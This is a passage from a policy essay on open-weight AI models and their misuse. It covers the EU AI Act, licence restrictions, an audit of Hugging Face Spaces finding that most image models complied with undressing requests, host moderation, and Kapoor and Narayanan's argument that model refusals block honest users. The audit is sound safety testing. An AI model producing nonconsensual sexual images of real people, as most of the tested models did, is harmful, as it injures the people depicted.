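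The concession does not cover precautions before release, which must still match the state of the art. But it creates an awkward incentive to publish weights, because a provider that does so has fewer duties afterwards than a competitor that keeps control, although its mistakes last longer. The Commission could correct this in its final guidelines by requiring more testing before a release that nobody can undo, which would be reasonable in return for the later leniency.

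Article 5 also protects a provider if users need "significant technical modification" to get forbidden pictures out of the system. The Act does not specify how much effort counts as significant. If a volunteer does the work once and uploads the result, thousands of others can use it without modifying anything. On a sensible reading, which Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann also propose, the altered copy is a new system with its own provider. Whether that provider is a company or a hobbyist then matters a great deal.

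### Licences that forbid certain uses

Some developers try to keep control through the licence. Stable Diffusion, an image generator published in 2022, came with a licence that forbids harassment, the exploitation of minors and several other uses, and obliges anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions. Meta's policy for its Llama language models forbids impersonating people without their consent and generating fake reviews. If the kettle seller used Llama to write reviews from its 500 invented customers, it would break Meta's terms as well as consumer law.

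There is hardly any record of developers enforcing such terms. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley found in 2024 that users violated them constantly. Developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms. Henderson and Lemley think the terms may not be enforceable. Copyright probably does not protect model weights, because a training process produces them rather than a human author. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so it does not bind someone who gets the file from a friend without agreeing to the terms.

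The best-known violation did not lead to a lawsuit. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military chatbot on Llama. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and violated its policy.

Microsoft had more success when the misuse happened on its own computers. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, it accused a group of using stolen credentials to access its hosted AI service and reselling that access. Customers had used the service to make fake sexual pictures of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft could see the traffic, got a court order to seize one of the group's websites and later named four of the group's members. It could not see any traffic when people misused VibeVoice on their own computers.

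A developer can lose the open-source exemption by adding restrictive terms to its licence. Under the Commission's guidance on general-purpose models, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not count as free and open-source. Meta's licence, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, does not qualify either. The Commission allows proportionate restrictions that protect safety or fundamental rights, so a clause against cloning voices without consent should not affect the exemption. Such a clause probably helps hosts most, because they can remove an altered copy for breaking the licence without first deciding whether it breaks the law.

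### The audit of Hugging Face

Hugging Face does more than store files. Its "Spaces" let anyone try a model in a web browser, without installing anything, often on the company's own hardware. In July 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, examined them for AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology companies. The audit had three parts:

| Question | Method | Result |
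|---|---|---|
| Do the Spaces filter anything? | A language model read the source code of the most-liked Spaces that output images or video | 3% showed output moderation, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures |
| Can the models undress people? | The researchers took the models behind leading image-editing Spaces and gave each one the same plain request, with an AI-generated picture of a woman | 7 of 9 complied |
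| What do users ask for? | The researchers put up image-editing Spaces of their own for a week and recorded the requests | 73% of 1,081 requests were sexual |

The researchers' own Spaces always returned an error message instead of a picture, so the experiment produced no images. The researchers logged no accounts or internet addresses. They did not advertise the Spaces as sexual, and they told users not to upload personal information or pictures they had no rights to. Another model sorted the requests, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

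Of the roughly 790 sexual requests, 83 percent were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95 percent of those people were women. About 53 of the sexual requests, or 6.7 percent, concerned a minor. Only 3.6 percent of requests involved recognisable public figures. Most of the targets were ordinary people, though the researchers could not tell how many were real and how many were AI-generated.

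The 73 percent is the least certain of the findings. It is a share of distinct requests, and the researchers did not track users, so a few persistent people may account for many of them. Every request failed, so someone determined to get a result may have rephrased it several times, while someone who wanted to remove a background may have tried once and gone elsewhere. Bouchaud and Semenzin call the figure a lower bound because openly sexual Spaces would attract more such requests. But it could be too high for image editing in general, since people with ordinary edits can use mainstream tools, while people whom those tools have refused look for unfamiliar ones.

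The finding on moderation is better supported but narrower. The language model checked only what each Space's author had written, so it would have missed a safeguard built into the model the Space runs, and it may have misread some code. The sample also left out private Spaces. The test of the nine models used only one request and one picture. But the request contained no trick, and a model that failed this test is unlikely to do better against a user who tries to get round its safeguards. The refusals are weaker evidence, because the researchers did not try to get round them.

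Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, contrasts these results with Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which refuse such requests, and notes that the tools sit upstream of the apps the EU has banned. This is only partly right, because a Space with a button for uploading a picture is itself an AI system in the ordinary sense, and its author may well be a provider under Article 5 if the activity is commercial. Article 5 is harder to apply to the model file behind the Space.

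### What the host could do

Hugging Face's rules already forbid sexual content without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. The company acknowledged to the press a "gap" in the safeguards some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on it. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

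Both remarks appear in a letter to the company's chief executive from Senator Maggie Hassan, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published on 30 July. Hassan, the committee's senior Democrat, asked what review a Space goes through before it becomes public, how many tools the company had found and removed, and what exactly made filtering impossible. She also asked what roles the host, the operator of a Space, the model's developer and any outside service each have in preventing misuse, and requested answers by 20 August. Hassan wrote as an individual senator, and the committee, which studies economic policy, cannot put forward bills. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that France's children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the audit to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom.

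Hugging Face's technical argument is partly sound. It cannot see what people do with a model after downloading it, and Spaces run whatever code their creators write, so no single filter would work for all of them. But a host can find out which Spaces undress people by trying them, as an inspector could try face-swap apps, without scanning every output. An update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), dated 5 August, described a prototype that tests Spaces automatically and had found some that could produce such images. AI Forensics built the prototype and wants hosts to adopt it, and the update gives no error rate, so this shows only that the approach is feasible. Still, Hugging Face has far more engineers than AI Forensics, and it has access to every Space.

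Earlier reports show that models of real people can stay online when a host waits for complaints. In 2025, under pressure from payment processors, the platform Civitai banned image models of real people. Users then moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Reporters for Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* sent the company the addresses of models they had found, and it removed only some of them. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that most of the uploaders apparently still had their accounts a year later, although some or all of their content was gone.

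*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 small add-on models on public platforms, mostly on Civitai, that teach a general image generator one person's appearance. They had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since late 2022. These files are the clearest case for removal by a host, because the title often names the target and the files have no general use. Removing a model of a particular actress affects hardly any lawful users, unlike removing a general model.

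When Hugging Face stores a file, its legal position resembles that of any other website that carries users' uploads. Its position is different when it runs a Space, because the picture passes through a computer it controls. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* notes that the Digital Services Act can compel online platforms to run their services properly but does not cover standalone nudification tools. A Space is a tool inside a platform, much as Grok was inside X, so European regulators may have more power over Spaces than over separate apps.

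Hugging Face will also be a more attractive defendant. The chip maker NVIDIA has agreed to buy it for 12.9 billion dollars. NVIDIA's chief executive promised that the platform would stay open to everyone, as Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) reported in September. The cases against Meta and Clearview suggest that a host with money and much to lose will pay more attention to regulators than a small one. But if Hugging Face becomes much stricter, some uploaders will leave, as some left Civitai.

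### Faces, voices and text after release

Models that compute face embeddings have been available for download for years, yet people still usually cannot identify a passer-by. In 2024 two Harvard students showed how close that ability is by connecting camera glasses to online services and identifying people they met, but they relied on the public face search engine PimEyes rather than a collection of faces of their own. Rules on galleries, the collections of faces that a model's output is matched against, therefore remain easier to enforce after a model's release than any other legal line. Regulators can still order a company to stop scraping, fine police forces that search its collection, and take a feature like NameTag seriously before it has a database.

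The protection is weaker for small galleries. An employee who wants to recognise 500 colleagues through smart glasses can collect their portraits from the company website and store the face templates in 64 kilobytes, at 128 bytes each. This would probably break data protection law in Europe, but nobody would notice. Large galleries could also leak, as models have. If somebody stole and published the few terabytes of templates behind a face search engine, they would be as hard to recall as VibeVoice.

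Voice cloning needs only a short recording, so there is no database for the law to regulate, and a model that runs at home has no consent check. The law can still regulate what people do with the clone. A publisher that sells an audiobook in a stolen voice can face a claim under state law, and it has an address, a bank account and a contract with whoever supplied the recording. The distinction between licensed and unlicensed voices can still be enforced when someone sells the result openly. Enforcement is weakest for private calls, where only the listener hears the voice and the sensible defence is to hang up and call the real person.

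Generating text requires no source material, but releasing language models' weights hardly affects the law on fake reviews, because the FTC's rule does not depend on who or what wrote them. Marketplace order records also remain as useful for checking reviews. The duty to watermark text becomes harder to enforce, because a seller can choose an open model without a watermark.

Rules on the tool can still be enforced against anyone who sells it and against hosts of files that plainly target one person. They do little against a general model, which is lawful, or a file that has already spread. Rules on purpose remain partly enforceable. If a company adapts an open model to watch its employees, staff can complain and an inspector can demand records, but a private person has no such staff or records.

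### Should developers withhold weights?

One answer to these gaps is not to publish the weights of models that people could misuse badly. The main case against this comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues. They accept that developers of open models cannot monitor use or take a model back, but argue that regulators should judge such models by their marginal risk, the risk they add to what people can already do. Estimating it means first defining the threat, then working out how serious it was and how well existing defences worked without open models. The next step is to look for evidence of what open models add, and for ways to defend against that added risk. For several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues found that the existing research was not enough to answer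 these questions.

Kapoor made a related argument with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). Whether a persuasive email is marketing or phishing depends on who sends it, to whom and with what link, and a model asked to write one does not have that information. Making the model refuse would therefore block honest users or fail to stop dishonest ones, and defences such as the email provider's filters work better. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) extended their argument to policy. It favours strengthening such defences over trying to keep capable models in a few hands, which is hard to enforce and leaves society dependent on a few companies whose failure would affect everyone.

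The industry agrees, though it has commercial reasons to. In July 2026, more than 200 companies and organisations signed an open letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". One signatory, NVIDIA, sells the chips on which people run open models. AlgorithmWatch, which has no such commercial interest, also warned legislators this year against overregulating open-source development.

The opposing argument is that a rule requiring consent for cloning protects people only if somebody can check for consent. Once a model runs on a million private computers, nobody can, and the people the rule is meant to protect are as exposed as if it did not exist. The law can act on everyone at once only before release. On this view, a developer that publishes a model without cleaning its training data, and a host that does not look for obvious misuse, contribute to harm that they could have foreseen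 and reduced. The audit of Hugging Face is the best recent evidence for this view.

Marginal risk is the right measure, but its results differ across the three fields. Open language models add almost nothing to the problem of fake reviews, because any chatbot or copywriter will write one. For face recognition, the gallery matters far more than the network. An open voice model added little risk in 2025, when four of the six commercial services that Consumer Reports tested required only a declaration. If those services all adopted a proper consent check, the same open model would add a good deal. The measure depends on the available alternatives, which include earlier open models. A developer can always point out that its release is only slightly better than the last one, but after ten such releases the total added risk may be large.

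Intimate images are the strongest case for restricting open release. The leading chatbots refuse a plain request that seven of nine downloadable models fulfilled. Defenders of open release could answer that 109 face-swap apps did the same without filters, and that openly criminal sites exist. But some of those services may run on open models, in which case they are part of the effect of open release. Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred remedy is also weak here. An email provider can stop a phishing message before it reaches the victim, but there is no such checkpoint when a pupil makes a nude picture of a classmate at home and shows it around on a phone.

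Withholding all image models would be disproportionate, since most people use them for harmless pictures. Developers can instead decide what a model learns. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts on dangerous biology from a language model's training data before training it. The model resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge afterwards, and its general abilities hardly suffered. Whether this works as well for nude pictures is uncertain, because the missing material is much easier to find and the model must learn about bodies anyway to draw clothed people. Filtering would at least make it harder to use the model to undress somebody, and the AI Act treats a system that needs significant modification to do this more leniently than one that does it on request.

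Microsoft chose a similar compromise for speech. When it published a smaller VibeVoice model in December 2025, it supplied a set of ready-made voices that the model could use directly and asked anyone who wanted another voice to contact the company. A patient who hopes to speak again in their own voice has to write to Microsoft first, which is a real drawback, though a smaller one than having no model at all.
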